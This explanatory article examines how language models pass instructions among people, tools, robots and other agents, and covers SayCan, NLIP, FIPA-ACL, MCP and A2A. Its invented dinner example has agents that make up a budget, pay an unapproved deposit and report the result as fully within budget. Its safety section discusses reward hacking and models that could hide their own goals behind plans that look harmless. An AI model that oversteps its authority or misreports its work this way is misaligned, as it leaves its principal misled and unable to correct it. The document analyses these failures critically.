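# Large language models as interfaces between people and AI agents, and between AI agents

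## How language models carry instructions to and between AI agents

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Most people first used such models as chatbots that answer questions and draft letters, but people now also use them to carry out tasks. A language model can turn a request written in ordinary words into commands for software, for a robot or for other programs built on language models. When one of those programs passes part of the job to another, it usually does so in writing too. The language model then works as an interface, passing on a person's request and returning the results.

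### From text to action

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted to numbers. Its context is all the text available to it when it produces its next output, such as instructions, earlier messages and documents. Its only other source of information is what it learned in training.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out in a 2024 explainer that text covers far more than conversation. Computer code and commands to machines are also text, so a text predictor can act by writing them. Developers wrap the model in ordinary software, often called scaffolding, which looks for commands in the model's output and carries them out. A command to an outside program is called a tool call. If the model writes a call to a calendar tool to check Friday evening, the scaffolding looks up the calendar and adds the answer to the context, and the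 model continues from there.

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as answer. The tools can be physical, and CSET's early examples include PaLM-E, a Google model that turned plain English into robot commands, and ChemCrow, a system that sent instructions to robotic chemistry equipment. Expectations were modest enough then that a four-step plan for picking up an object counted as a success.

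An agent's principal is the person or body on whose behalf it acts. Delegation means handing over a task together with authority to decide how to do it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) stresses that delegation involves assigning responsibility and accountability for the outcome as well as dividing up the work. Agents can also delegate. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents, and a subagent is an agent that receives its task from another agent. A handoff is the message, including any attached files, by which one agent passes work or results to another.

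In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an ordinary subagent starts with a fresh context that contains none of the conversation so far. According to Anthropic's documentation, the main agent can pass it content only through a single written prompt, so that prompt must include any file path, error message or earlier decision the subagent needs. Only the subagent's final message returns to the main agent, which may summarise it before the user sees it. Anthropic chose this isolation so that a subagent can read dozens of files without filling up the main agent's context. Alternatively, a "fork" copies the whole conversation to the subagent. Subagents can also start their own subagents, so one prompt may lead to a tree of subagents.

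Language models carry instructions over three kinds of link. From person to agent, a human writes an instruction and a model interprets it. From agent to tool or robot, only the sender interprets anything; a calendar program, for example, runs a well-formed query exactly as written, even if the date is wrong. From agent to agent, models interpret at both ends. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate efficiently when one can treat another like a tool, with a defined input and output, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy.

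### A dinner for eight

An invented example illustrates all three links. On Tuesday, Nadia writes to her assistant, an orchestrator with access to her calendar and their past conversations: "Could you sort out a nice dinner for eight on Friday, not too expensive?" She does not mention that it is her father's seventieth birthday, that he is hard of hearing, or that she would be reluctant to pay more than £40 a head, including wine. A week earlier, she told the assistant that her sister is vegetarian.

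The orchestrator first has to decide what Nadia wants, since her words could mean a restaurant table, a caterer or a shopping list. It decides she wants a restaurant, sees in the calendar that she is free from seven, and briefs a search subagent: "Find a well-reviewed restaurant in the city centre with a table for eight this Friday at 7.30 pm. Budget up to £60 per person. Hold the table and report back."

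Nearly every phrase in that brief changes the original request. The orchestrator guessed the £60 and the restaurant. It also guessed that "nice" meant "well-reviewed", a poor guess for a man who needs a quiet room. It added the city centre and permission to hold a table. It left out the vegetarian sister, whom it could have found in its own records, and the subagent has no way to learn about her. None of the instructions, including the original request, mentioned the birthday.

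The subagent then uses a tool call to query a restaurant database for eight seats, a price below £60 and, as its measure of "nice", a rating above 4.5. It picks a result and writes to the restaurant's booking agent, which has a different principal: "Do you have a table for eight on Friday at 7.30 pm, at no more than £60 per person?" The booking agent replies: "Yes. Parties of eight take our set menu at £58 per person, drinks not included. We charge a deposit of £80, refundable until noon on Thursday. Shall I hold the table?" The subagent accepts, guessing that the budget covered only food and that permission to hold a table included permission to pay a deposit.

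It reports to the orchestrator: "Table held for eight, Friday 7.30 pm, rated 4.7, £58 per person, within budget." This leaves out the set menu, the drinks and the deposit with its Thursday deadline. The orchestrator then tells Nadia: "Done! You have a table for eight at a highly rated restaurant on Friday at 7.30, within your budget."

Nadia never gave a budget. The orchestrator made one up, the subagent treated it as a fact, and it came back to her as if she had set it. A record of provenance, meaning where each claim or instruction came from, would have exposed the guess, but none of the messages included one.

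### Misunderstanding a task and botching it

A receiver acting on a message can make an interpretation error, where it takes on a different task from the one the sender meant, or an execution error, where it understands the task but does it wrongly. Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, give the example "Who designed this building?", which asks for a person's name. Answering "an architect" is an interpretation error, and naming the wrong architect is an execution error.

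They model each exchange as a chain with four parts: the task the sender intends, the message, the task the receiver infers from it, and the action. Interpretation fails if the inferred task is not equivalent to the intended one. Execution fails if the action scores below some threshold. A receiver can therefore misinterpret the task and still reach the threshold. For example, if the highly rated restaurant happens to be quiet, Nadia is pleased, and the misreading of "nice" stays hidden until she next uses the word.

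In the dinner chain, the £60 limit is an interpretation error by the orchestrator. If the subagent had understood "this Friday" but booked the Friday after, that would have been an execution error. The omission about the sister is harder to classify. The orchestrator had the information but wrote a bad brief, which looks like poor execution of its own job. An error made on one link can also reach the next as a clear instruction. The subagent understood "£60" exactly as the orchestrator meant it, so it was hardly at fault for looking at £58 menus.

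The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Nadia can prevent one misreading by writing "£40 a head including wine", but no rewording will help an agent that muddles its dates. That agent needs a check on its work, or a better model. How a message is interpreted also depends on which model receives it. Yang and colleagues imagine a hospital triage system in which one model interprets "prioritise urgent cases" in terms of the severity of symptoms and another in terms of time. A sender who tests the message on one of these models learns little about how the other will interpret it.

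Interpretation errors are hard to observe because nobody can look up which task a model inferred while it was working. Yang and colleagues estimate them indirectly by showing the receiver the same message in a separate call and asking it to choose between the intended task, a similar task and "none of these". They concede that seeing the options may change how the model reads the message, so the test estimates misreading under test conditions, and any link to misreading in live work remains an assumption.

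### Why instructions in words leave discretion

Nadia would have handed over decisions even if there had been no errors. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) call this unavoidable in *Babysitting AI Agents*, a study of complaints from people who use agents. A request such as "fix a piece of code" does not define how to fix it, so the agent has to decide what the request means, which steps to take and what to report afterwards. Anthropic's researchers make a similar point with the instruction "buy me new shoes", which leaves out the size, the budget and the delivery deadline.

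Nadia could add the price, the noise and the sister to her instructions, and then the deposit, the parking and what to do if the only free table is at six. Each addition settles one choice, but she would have to foresee them all, and by then she would have done most of the planning herself. People delegate largely to avoid making those choices. How much they hand over varies, and Tomašev and colleagues place delegation on a scale from something close to a fixed software routine to agents free to pursue any sub-goal without asking permission.

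Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Each prompt led Claude to take around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

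In these sessions, precise instructions went along with a larger role for the agent. Prompts from users whom the classifier rated as experts, partly because they framed their directions precisely, set off about twelve actions each, compared with five for novices. A person who knows exactly what the result must look like can apparently let the agent decide more of how to get there, though this is an association and experts may differ from novices in other ways.

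Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) rates translations and calculations as leaving little to Claude's judgment, and websites and games as leaving a lot. The amount of delegation can also vary by product for the same kind of output. A blog post typically took thirteen rounds of back-and-forth in Anthropic's chat and office products, but a single prompt in Claude Code.

### How much people delegate

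The share of "directive" conversations with Claude, in which users hand over a complete task, rose from 27% to 39% between January and August 2025, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index* of September 2025. Mittal and colleagues cite this rise to illustrate the growth of delegation, but they wrongly attribute it to Claude Code. The figures cover all uses of Claude, and coding made up 36% of the sample. The directive share did not simply keep rising. In February 2026 collaborative use rose slightly again in the chat product, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), while coding work was moving out of chat and into the channel that carries Claude Code's traffic. That move has made the chat figures a poor measure of delegation.

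Newer evidence comes from Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, whose weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026 (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, *The Shift to Agentic AI*, 2026). The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A language model estimated those durations from a 0.1% sample of individual accounts, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) advises readers to treat the estimates as showing the direction of change rather than exact values. Among OpenAI staff, 28.6% had five or more agents running at once at some point in one week of June, while roughly two thirds of Codex users outside the company never ran more than one at a time.

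These are the habits of keen users. Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the individuals active on either ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the preceding four weeks, compared with 17.3% of users with business accounts. Surveys of the general workforce give a better idea of how widespread AI use is. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports on a representative sample of 1,106 employed adults in July. Twenty per cent said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to hand to a colleague or contractor. More often, AI helped with only part of a task. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a much larger survey of 38,375 adults that summer, found that 55% of American workers do not use AI for their work even once a month.

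So a minority of people delegate heavily to agents, and most jobs still involve no delegation to them. These figures cover only what people delegate to agents, not what those agents then pass on to other agents. Anthropic considers it plausible that exchanges between agents will eventually outnumber those that involve a person.

### Five views on what should carry instructions

People propose at least five ways Nadia's dinner could have gone better. Some would keep ordinary language as the common medium, because it can express any request and anyone can read it; they think the assistant should have asked her what she wanted to spend. Others prefer structured messages in a form set by published agent protocols. A schema, a fixed set of named fields, would have forced the orchestrator to fill in "diet" and "price including drinks". A third group favors few handoffs and would have let one agent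 do the whole job with Nadia's earlier messages in view. A fourth would have agents exchange a model's internal states, the numbers it computes with, instead of words, arguing that writing them out as text loses information. A fifth wants direct human control, with Nadia setting the limits and approving the deposit herself. These groups disagree about whether the trouble comes from imprecise language, the repeated rewriting of the request or the authority passed along with it. They also disagree about how much it matters that a person can read what the agents send each other.

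## The case for ordinary language as the common medium

Nadia could write to her assistant without reading a manual, and her agents could ask the restaurant's agents about a table without anyone connecting them first. People who want to keep ordinary language as the common medium cite conveniences like these. They add that a sentence can express a goal that designers provided no option for, and that a person can later read what the agents wrote to each other.

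Yu Su's *Language agents* (2023) argues that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because people could converse with it, since its underlying abilities were probably not much better than those of earlier models. Su, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, also argues that agents can connect programs that nobody joined in advance. Every program has its own format for input and output, and programmers used to write the connections by hand. In Su's example, a person asks how their average weekly sleep has changed over six months. An agent can fetch the records with a database query, write a short Python program to work out the averages and pass the result to a charting tool. Su called agents "very unstable" at such work in 2023, but coding agents now do it routinely.

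*Interactive Natural Language Processing*, a 2023 survey, argues that addressing language models in ordinary language is the most effective way to draw out what they know, because they learn mostly from ordinary text. It concedes that natural language always remains subjective and variable, even when writers impose some structure on it.

### How a robot chooses its next step

Robots make the mechanism easy to see because the words have to produce movement. In 2022, a language model could describe how to clean up a spill, but it had no information about what a particular robot could do. It might offer to call a cleaner or suggest a vacuum cleaner the robot could not operate. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) built SayCan, a system that restricted the model to skills the robot had already learned, each with a short label such as "find a sponge".

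SayCan multiplies two numbers for each skill. The first is the probability that the language model assigns to the skill's label as the next step in carrying out the instruction. The model rates every label on the list rather than writing freely. The second is the chance that the skill will succeed from the robot's present situation. A separate program, trained on many successful and failed attempts, estimates this chance from the robot's camera image. For "Pick up the apple", the estimate is high when an apple is in view and low in an empty corridor.

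score = p(label fits the instruction) × p(skill succeeds in the present state)

Ahn and colleagues multiply the two probabilities because a skill helps only if it is the right one and it works. They assume that a failed skill makes no progress, so the chance of progress is proportional to the product.

Suppose someone says, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" In this invented example, the language model gives "find a sponge" a score of 0.5 and "use the vacuum" 0.4. The robot has a 0.8 chance of finding the sponge but only a 0.1 chance of using the vacuum successfully. Multiplying the two numbers gives the sponge 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and the vacuum 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. The language model's scores are close, but including the robot's chance of success makes the sponge's score ten times the vacuum's. SayCan carries out the first step, adds it to the text and scores the whole list again. "Pick up the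 sponge" then scores highest, followed in later rounds by "bring it to you" and "done", which leaves the person to wipe up the spill.

Ahn and colleagues tried 101 instructions in a mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills. Human raters judged 84% of the plans correct and 74% of the performances successful. In a real office kitchen, those figures were 81% and 60%. Removing either number in the product made the results worse. Without the estimates of success, correct plans fell to 67%. When the researchers skipped the language model and sent the whole instruction to the program that moved the robot, the robot completed none of the tasks.

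The system coped well with requests that described the action loosely. It planned correctly for all fifteen requests in the style of "Restock the rice chips on the far counter", and for 93% of those that spelled out the action, such as "Move the rice chips to the far counter". It did almost as well in Chinese, French and Spanish as in English. It did worse when the object was vague, planning correctly for only 67% of requests like "Bring me a fruit". It also struggled with negation, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple", although it improved when the model first wrote an explanation of what the person wanted.

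Teaching the planner about new skills was also easy. When the researchers added opening and closing drawers, they supplied the labels, the estimates of success and one example. The system then planned correctly for all 21 drawer requests, but the robot completed only a third of them.

SayCan let a person ask for anything in words, but its planner could still respond only with actions from a list. Being able to express a goal freely was of little use if the goal needed a skill that was not on the list. Su considers it a strong assumption that someone can supply a full list of possible actions at every step.

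### From a list to open instructions

Newer robot systems no longer use the list. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a planning model that sends instructions in unrestricted language to a motor model, which turns words and camera images into movements. If a user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London, the planner looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast and writes "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The motor model breaks this into steps that last a few seconds, such as "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe", and sometimes into single motions, such as "move the gripper to the left".

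The motor model also writes thoughts for its own use. Switching these on gave what the team calls a "sizable improvement" on tasks with many steps. The team explains that going straight from "sort the clothes" to arm movements is hard to learn, whereas a language model is already good at breaking a big instruction into small ones, which are easier to turn into movements. This is unexpected support for using language, since words help even within a single model that isn't communicating with another.

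In July 2026 the company released Gemini Robotics 2, which can control a whole humanoid robot. Its planner can handle tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, according to Parada (2026) in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. Developers declare a motor model to the planner as a tool, as they would a calendar or a search engine. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) tested the planner with a motor model on real robots, with one in simulation, and with a human operator moving the robot by remote control. The planner beat its predecessor in all three. This is good evidence that words can connect a planner to very different receivers, although a developer still has to set up each connection.

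*Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* (The Next Web, 2026) relays press reports that Google's system unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time, but tied a rubbish bag only 44% of the time and sealed a ziplock bag 40% of the time. These failures look like errors in handling the objects rather than in understanding the instructions, since "seal the bag" is hard to misread.

The planner also has to judge from video how the job is going. Hansen and Xu asked it to place video frames in one of five bands, from just started to nearly finished, and it chose the right band 57.4% of the time. It did better at finding the moment when something important happened, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of just under a second. The planner uses these judgments to decide when to send the next instruction, so even a clear instruction can be sent too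 early. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced a successor to the motor model in November, promising better dexterity and reliability.

### Software that talks to software

HuggingGPT, which Shen, Song and colleagues presented in 2023, applied the same idea to software. ChatGPT was the planner, and in place of a robot's skills it had the models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models with written descriptions. A user might ask for a picture of a girl reading a book in the same pose as a boy in a photograph, with a spoken description of the result. ChatGPT first split this request into tasks, such as extracting the pose, making the picture, describing it and reading the description aloud. It then used the descriptions on Hugging Face to choose a model for each task, and the system ran the models in order. Finally, ChatGPT reported the results to the user.

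HuggingGPT could use a new model given only a description of it, with no special code to link it to the others. But ChatGPT had to write its plan in a structured format rather than free text, because ordinary software had to run it. The plan was a list with named fields, including one that recorded which tasks depended on others.

People who favour ordinary language differ on how much of such a system should use it. Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models are General-Purpose Interfaces*, treat it as a programming language that a language model "compiles" for other models, and they want results to come back as free text that anyone can understand. In their own system, however, specialised models for images and other inputs pass numbers to a language model, so only the exchange with the user is in words.

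In *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind*, Zhuge, Liu, Faccio and colleagues (2023) also have models talk to each other. They built societies of up to 129 models that interviewed one another to answer questions about images, write captions or generate 3D objects. Because every member used the same language, the researchers could add new ones without redesigning the rest. They imagine societies with billions of members, some of them human. Being able to add members easily is an advantage, but it doesn't settle who should talk to whom, and Zhuge and colleagues list the right social structure among the unsolved questions.

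### A standard for messages in plain language

Each of these systems had a single designer. Agents that belong to different companies need at least some shared conventions, if only about where a message starts and how to show who sent it. Aiyagari (2025) argues in *An Overview of the Natural Language Interaction Protocol* that an open community should write those conventions, and that they should be a standard both officially and in practice.

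Ecma International, the Geneva body that maintains the standard behind JavaScript, published the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) on 10 December 2025. An open-source consortium had begun work on it in March 2024 (Ecma International, 2025). Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol* (2026) argues for ordinary language by pointing out that each bank, shop and restaurant has its own app with its own protocol, while a customer can talk to the staff of all of them in one language.

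Ecma International (2025) calls NLIP an "envelope protocol", which fits because the core standard, Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025), mostly specifies what goes around a message. Each message has three required fields. "Format" gives the kind of content, such as text, an image or a location, "subformat" narrows it down, and "content" holds the message itself. When Nadia's subagent asked the restaurant for a table, these fields would have contained "text", "English" and the subagent's question, word for word. A message can also have further parts, such as a photograph to go with a complaint.

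Some parts carry tokens, which are strings of characters that the receiver must send back unchanged. The sender uses them to recognise a continuing conversation or to check the other side's identity. A message marked "control" concerns policies or settings rather than the task. Every system that conforms to the standard must handle English text. Any system in real use must also encrypt its messages and meet one of the sets of requirements in Ecma International's *Security profiles for Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025).

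NLIP does not standardise what the content means. It has no field for price, diet or what an agent may agree to on someone's behalf. Ecma regards this as an advantage. Most protocols require both sides to use the same data structure, so a change on one side can force an upgrade on the other. With NLIP, an agent can write "I am running on port 8000 locally", and each receiver's language model converts the sentence into the format its own software uses. Supporters of formal agent languages, which fix the kinds of message agents may send and what each kind means, see this freedom as the problem. NLIP would have delivered the orchestrator's made-up £60 limit without any sign that something was wrong.

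### Are agents that plan in words safer?

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that people are less likely to lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it is a language agent. By AGI they mean an agent that can make and pursue complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. A language agent's goals, beliefs and plans are sentences in ordinary language, kept in files that a language model reads and updates.

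"Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe" compares language agents with agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a mathematical reward stands in for the goal. One team wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face, so the agent flipped the brick over instead of stacking it. A developer could tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, and its common sense would rule out flipping. Another agent learned to open chests in a setting where keys were scarce, and kept collecting keys even when it had more than enough. A language agent can work out that spare keys are useless once there are no more chests to open.

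Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimate the benefit by adjusting figures from Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith gives a probability of 0.4 that, if AGI arrives, safe systems will be much harder to build than similar unsafe ones. His next three probabilities each assume that the earlier steps have happened: 0.65 that some systems will meet conditions that lead them to seek power, 0.4 that this permanently disempowers humanity, and 0.95 that the result counts as an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the four gives about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third figures by ten and halve the second, which lowers the result to 0.05%. When they instead halve the first and third and reduce the second by a quarter, the result is 1.9%.

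The risk falls about 200-fold in one calculation and fivefold in the other, depending on the number assigned to "very substantially". Both calculations are meant as illustrations. The arithmetic cannot justify the cuts themselves, which depend entirely on the argument about goals and readability.

That argument is vulnerable if the language model inside the agent has goals of its own, because the model could then write a plan that looks harmless but serves them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that nobody tells the model that its output drives an agent, and that it could keep a long-term scheme going only by writing it in the agent's memory, where people could find it. The first half of this reply is out of date. Developers now train models for agent work and tell them which tools they control. Much of that training uses reinforcement learning, which brings back the reward function that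 the argument was meant to avoid. The second half depends on whether a model's written plans reflect what drives its behaviour.

The argument also leaves out some dangers. A commenter on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's Alignment Forum post complained that it did not discuss attacks on the underlying model. When another philosopher objected that well-aligned systems could be useful to malicious people, Kirk-Giannini replied that the original claim concerned only loss of control. Even so, people can check and correct a goal written in English more easily than one encoded in a reward function, and this advantage does not depend on any of the percentages.

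### When a fluent message hides a guess

An empty budget field would have shown that Nadia had set no limit, but a sentence may not show that anything is missing. A language model can fill the gap in the same confident prose it uses to pass on a fact. SayCan at least recorded scores for its alternatives, so a developer could see the sponge at 0.40 and the vacuum at 0.04 and would notice if the two were close. But an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage" reaches the motor model without the other options the planner might have chosen.

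Supporters of ordinary language reply that it also lets the receiver ask for clarification. In an invented example from Ecma International, an agent registers with a directory and describes itself as idempotent, meaning that repeating a request to it has no further effect. The directory's model records the opposite by mistake, then repeats the entry back to the agent, which corrects it.

In a less reassuring companion example, the directory asks a different agent whether it is idempotent, and the agent replies that it cannot interpret the question. The directory records "no" and reads that back, and the agent confirms it. Ecma uses this example to show how systems with different data formats can work together, but the agent has confirmed the answer to a question it did not understand. NLIP also does not require agents to read messages back.

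Su recommends that agents ask a person to confirm any action that changes something in the outside world. Otherwise, an assistant that mishears "Sara" as "Satya" might invite the company's chief executive to a meeting. Su cites a conversational assistant in Microsoft Outlook that asked before every such action, but warns that constant questions soon become a burden. Google DeepMind is looking for a compromise between always asking and never asking. Parada describes its new robot safety benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the planner can refuse unsafe tool calls, predict whether a task is possible and ask for human help when it is uncertain.

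## The case for structured and formal messages

An agent has to notice that it is uncertain before it can ask for help. People who favour structured messages want the format to expose missing information even when the agent overlooks it. In Nadia's request, for example, an empty budget field would have shown that the budget was missing.

Edsger Dijkstra's *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979) is the classic statement of this view. Programmers had long complained that computers carry out instructions even when they contain obvious mistakes, and some hoped to instruct machines in ordinary English or Dutch. Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, doubted that this would make life easier for people. He argued that communicating across an interface itself takes work, and that changing the interface can increase the work on both sides.

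Formal notation has a few simple rules that a machine can check. Early machine code had almost no redundancy, so a mistake usually produced a wrong answer. In later programming languages, many mistakes produced error messages instead. Dijkstra considered this a great improvement, though some programmers found the messages annoying. He thought the "naturalness" of ordinary language was the ease of making "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". He also argued that mathematics stalled while it was verbal and advanced once Vieta, Descartes and Leibniz designed symbols for it. That history is oversimplified, since al-Khwarizmi solved quadratic equations entirely in words, but symbols did make it possible for schoolchildren to solve them.

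People now program in natural language every day with Claude Code and Codex, so Dijkstra's essay was wrong to expect this to fail. But these agents still write their programs in formal languages, and the computer still rejects some of their mistakes before anything runs. A more serious limit of the argument is that a formal rule can accept a made-up value. For example, a rule that a budget must be a positive number, which would reject "not too expensive", still accepts the £60 that Nadia's orchestrator made up.

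A structured message such as "party: 8, vegetarians: 1" is as easy to read as a sentence, so readability alone is no reason to prefer ordinary language, although its supporters also cite readability as an advantage. Recto (2025) points out in *Text is Not the Universal Interface* that "text" can mean either a data format or free-form language. Programs can process a data format by rule, as with the list of file names that a Unix command prints, while free-form language has to be interpreted by the receiver. People can read, search, compare and store both kinds.

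Recto borrows another phrase from Dijkstra, who said in 1984 that fuzzy interfaces create "an illusion of power". Because users can describe any problem to a language model, they expect it to solve any problem. Models have improved greatly since Recto wrote, but a form still shows more clearly what the program behind it can do.

### The agent languages of the 1990s

Researchers designed formal languages for software agents long before language models could write to each other. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA in the early 1990s. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body founded in Switzerland in 1996, developed FIPA-ACL, which replaced KQML.

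Both languages draw on speech act theory, in which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle studied how people do things by speaking, such as promising or giving orders. Each message names the act it performs, its "performative", separately from its content. "The table is free" and "Is the table free?" have the same content and different performatives. In FIPA-ACL, the restaurant's booking agent could have told Nadia's subagent the price like this:

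| Field | Value | What it tells the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| performative | inform | This is a statement, not a question or a request |
| sender | booking-agent | Who is making the statement |
| receiver | search-subagent | Who should act on it |
| content | price_per_person(set_menu, 58) | The statement itself |
| language | Prolog | The notation of the content |
| ontology | restaurant-booking | The dictionary that defines terms such as "price_per_person" |
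| in-reply-to | query-17 | The question it answers |
| conversation-id | friday-dinner | The exchange it belongs to |

The performative is the only compulsory field, but the optional ontology field could have prevented one of the errors in the dinner chain. If the shared dictionary had separate terms for the price of the food and the price of the whole meal, the subagent would have had to choose one when it asked for a limit of £60.

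FIPA-ACL defines "inform" by the mental state of the sender. An agent *s* may inform an agent *r* of a statement *p* only if *s* believes *p* and does not already believe that *r* has a view on it. The intended result is that *r* believes *p* too. With B for "believes", the definition is roughly:

before sending: Bₛ(p) and not Bₛ(r already has a view on p)

intended result: Bᵣ(p)

*Let Me Talk to You!* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) gives a similar definition of "tell" in KQML, in which the sender intends the receiver to believe the content, or at least to believe that the sender believes it. FIPA's definition rules out lies but allows honest mistakes. Nadia's subagent had taken the £60 limit as a fact, so its report that the table was "within budget" would have been a proper "inform".

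In *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998), Munindar Singh objected that nobody can enforce message definitions based on agents' beliefs. An observer cannot see what an agent believes, so when an "inform" message is false, the observer cannot tell whether the agent lied, which breaks the standard, or was mistaken, which does not. Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create.

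Researchers in this tradition write a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, condition, result), meaning that the debtor owes the creditor the result once the condition holds. The restaurant's offer would become C(booking agent, subagent, £80 deposit paid, table held for Friday at 7.30 pm). Anyone with the messages, the payment record and the restaurant's bookings could check whether the booking agent had met the commitment. This suits language models, since their beliefs are at least as hard to inspect as those of earlier software agents. It would not have helped Nadia with the deposit, because the commitment records what the two agents agreed but not whether she had allowed the payment.

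IBM, Hewlett-Packard, BT and Fujitsu all joined FIPA, and several research toolkits adopted its message format, but the standards never won the commercial support their designers hoped for. FIPA, a Swiss organisation, dissolved in 2005, and a committee of the engineering body IEEE took over. A likely reason for the weak support is that companies would have had to agree on an ontology for each trade and build agents that could reason about beliefs, while ordinary web services let them exchange orders and prices without such agents. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, argues that research on multi-agent systems foundered partly because it relied on logics of obligation and on control theory, which suit devices under central command better than agents that can ignore a message.

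### How an agent calls a tool

Current protocols fix the outer form of a message and let a language model interpret the words inside, without trying to define beliefs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects agents to tools and sources of data. Its latest version dates from 28 July 2026, and the release notes from Model Context Protocol (2026) report close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits. Automated systems often download the same kit repeatedly, so this is not a count of users, but FIPA never had comparable uptake.

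A call normally starts with discovery, in which the agent's software requests a list of tools from a server, the program that offers them. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each tool comes with a name, a description in ordinary words and a schema for its input. In the specification's example, a weather tool has a single required field, "location", which takes any string of characters and is described as "City name or zip code".

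The language model reads the list, picks a tool and fills in the fields. Its software then sends the call in a message that also includes the protocol version and the calling program's name. If the call names a tool that does not exist, the server returns a standard error code, and the model is unlikely to be able to fix the problem. If a value is unusable, the server returns an explanation in words, such as "Invalid departure date: must be in the future", and the model can correct the date and try again. The server returns results as free text, structured data or both. A tool's designer can also publish a schema for the output, which the server must then follow.

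When information is missing, the server can reply "input required" and attach a question and a small schema for the answer. The agent's software collects the answer and repeats the original call. Supabase, a database company, welcomed this feature because its tools can now request the user's confirmation before they delete data or start a project that costs money. A restaurant could use the same feature to ask whether the customer accepts an £80 deposit.

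Designers can now also include conditions in input schemas, according to the notes on the Model Context Protocol (2026) release candidate. For example, a booking tool could require a deposit limit only for parties larger than six.

The July version also abolished sessions, in which the two sides exchanged details once and the server then recognised the caller. Every request now has to make sense on its own. A server that needs to keep track of something, such as a shopping basket, gives the model an identifier, and the model includes it in later calls. The Model Context Protocol team prefers this because the model can see the identifier and pass it from one tool to another. However, the model also has to copy the identifier correctly.

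These checks cover only the form of a message. "Newport" is a valid value for a field that takes a city, but the server cannot determine whether the user meant the one in Wales or the one in Rhode Island.

### How one agent gives a task to another

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for communication between agents. Google launched it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. IBM's rival protocol merged into it that August, and its first stable version, 1.0, appeared in March 2026. On 17 August 2026 it joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) argues that competitors will share a standard only if none of them controls it.

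*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) compares what an agent can see under the two protocols. An agent using MCP can see what input each tool takes, while one using A2A can see only a description of the other agent and the progress of the task. The other agent's tools, memory, model and plans stay hidden.

The description is an "agent card", a file that each agent publishes at a fixed address on its website. The card lists the agent's skills, where to reach it and how to prove one's identity to it. An agent looking for help reads the skill descriptions to decide where to send the work. These descriptions include sample requests, which Ghumare considers "closer to product copy than to documentation", so the choice of agent can depend on how a language model interprets promotional text.

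The first agent then sends a message, whose parts can be text, files, links or structured data. The other agent may answer at once or open a task with its own identifier. A task begins as "submitted" and moves to "working". It can pause as "input required" or "authorisation required", and it ends as "completed", "failed", "cancelled" or "rejected". Sending a message to a task that has ended produces an error. The other agent returns the task's output, such as a document or a booking, as an "artifact".

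In the dinner example, the restaurant's question about the deposit would have put the task into the "input required" state. Software watching the task could then have seen that a decision was pending, which a stream of sentences would not have shown. But A2A lets the agent that sent the task answer the question, and Nadia's subagent would probably have said yes, as it did before.

Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, used A2A to connect three specialist agents to its assistant. Their report, the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, says that A2A does not carry the identity of the person asking or enough provenance for a second person to check an answer. Separate standards for identity and permission are meant to fill the first gap. The engineers would still choose A2A again, because the alternative was to write a separate set of rules for each agent.

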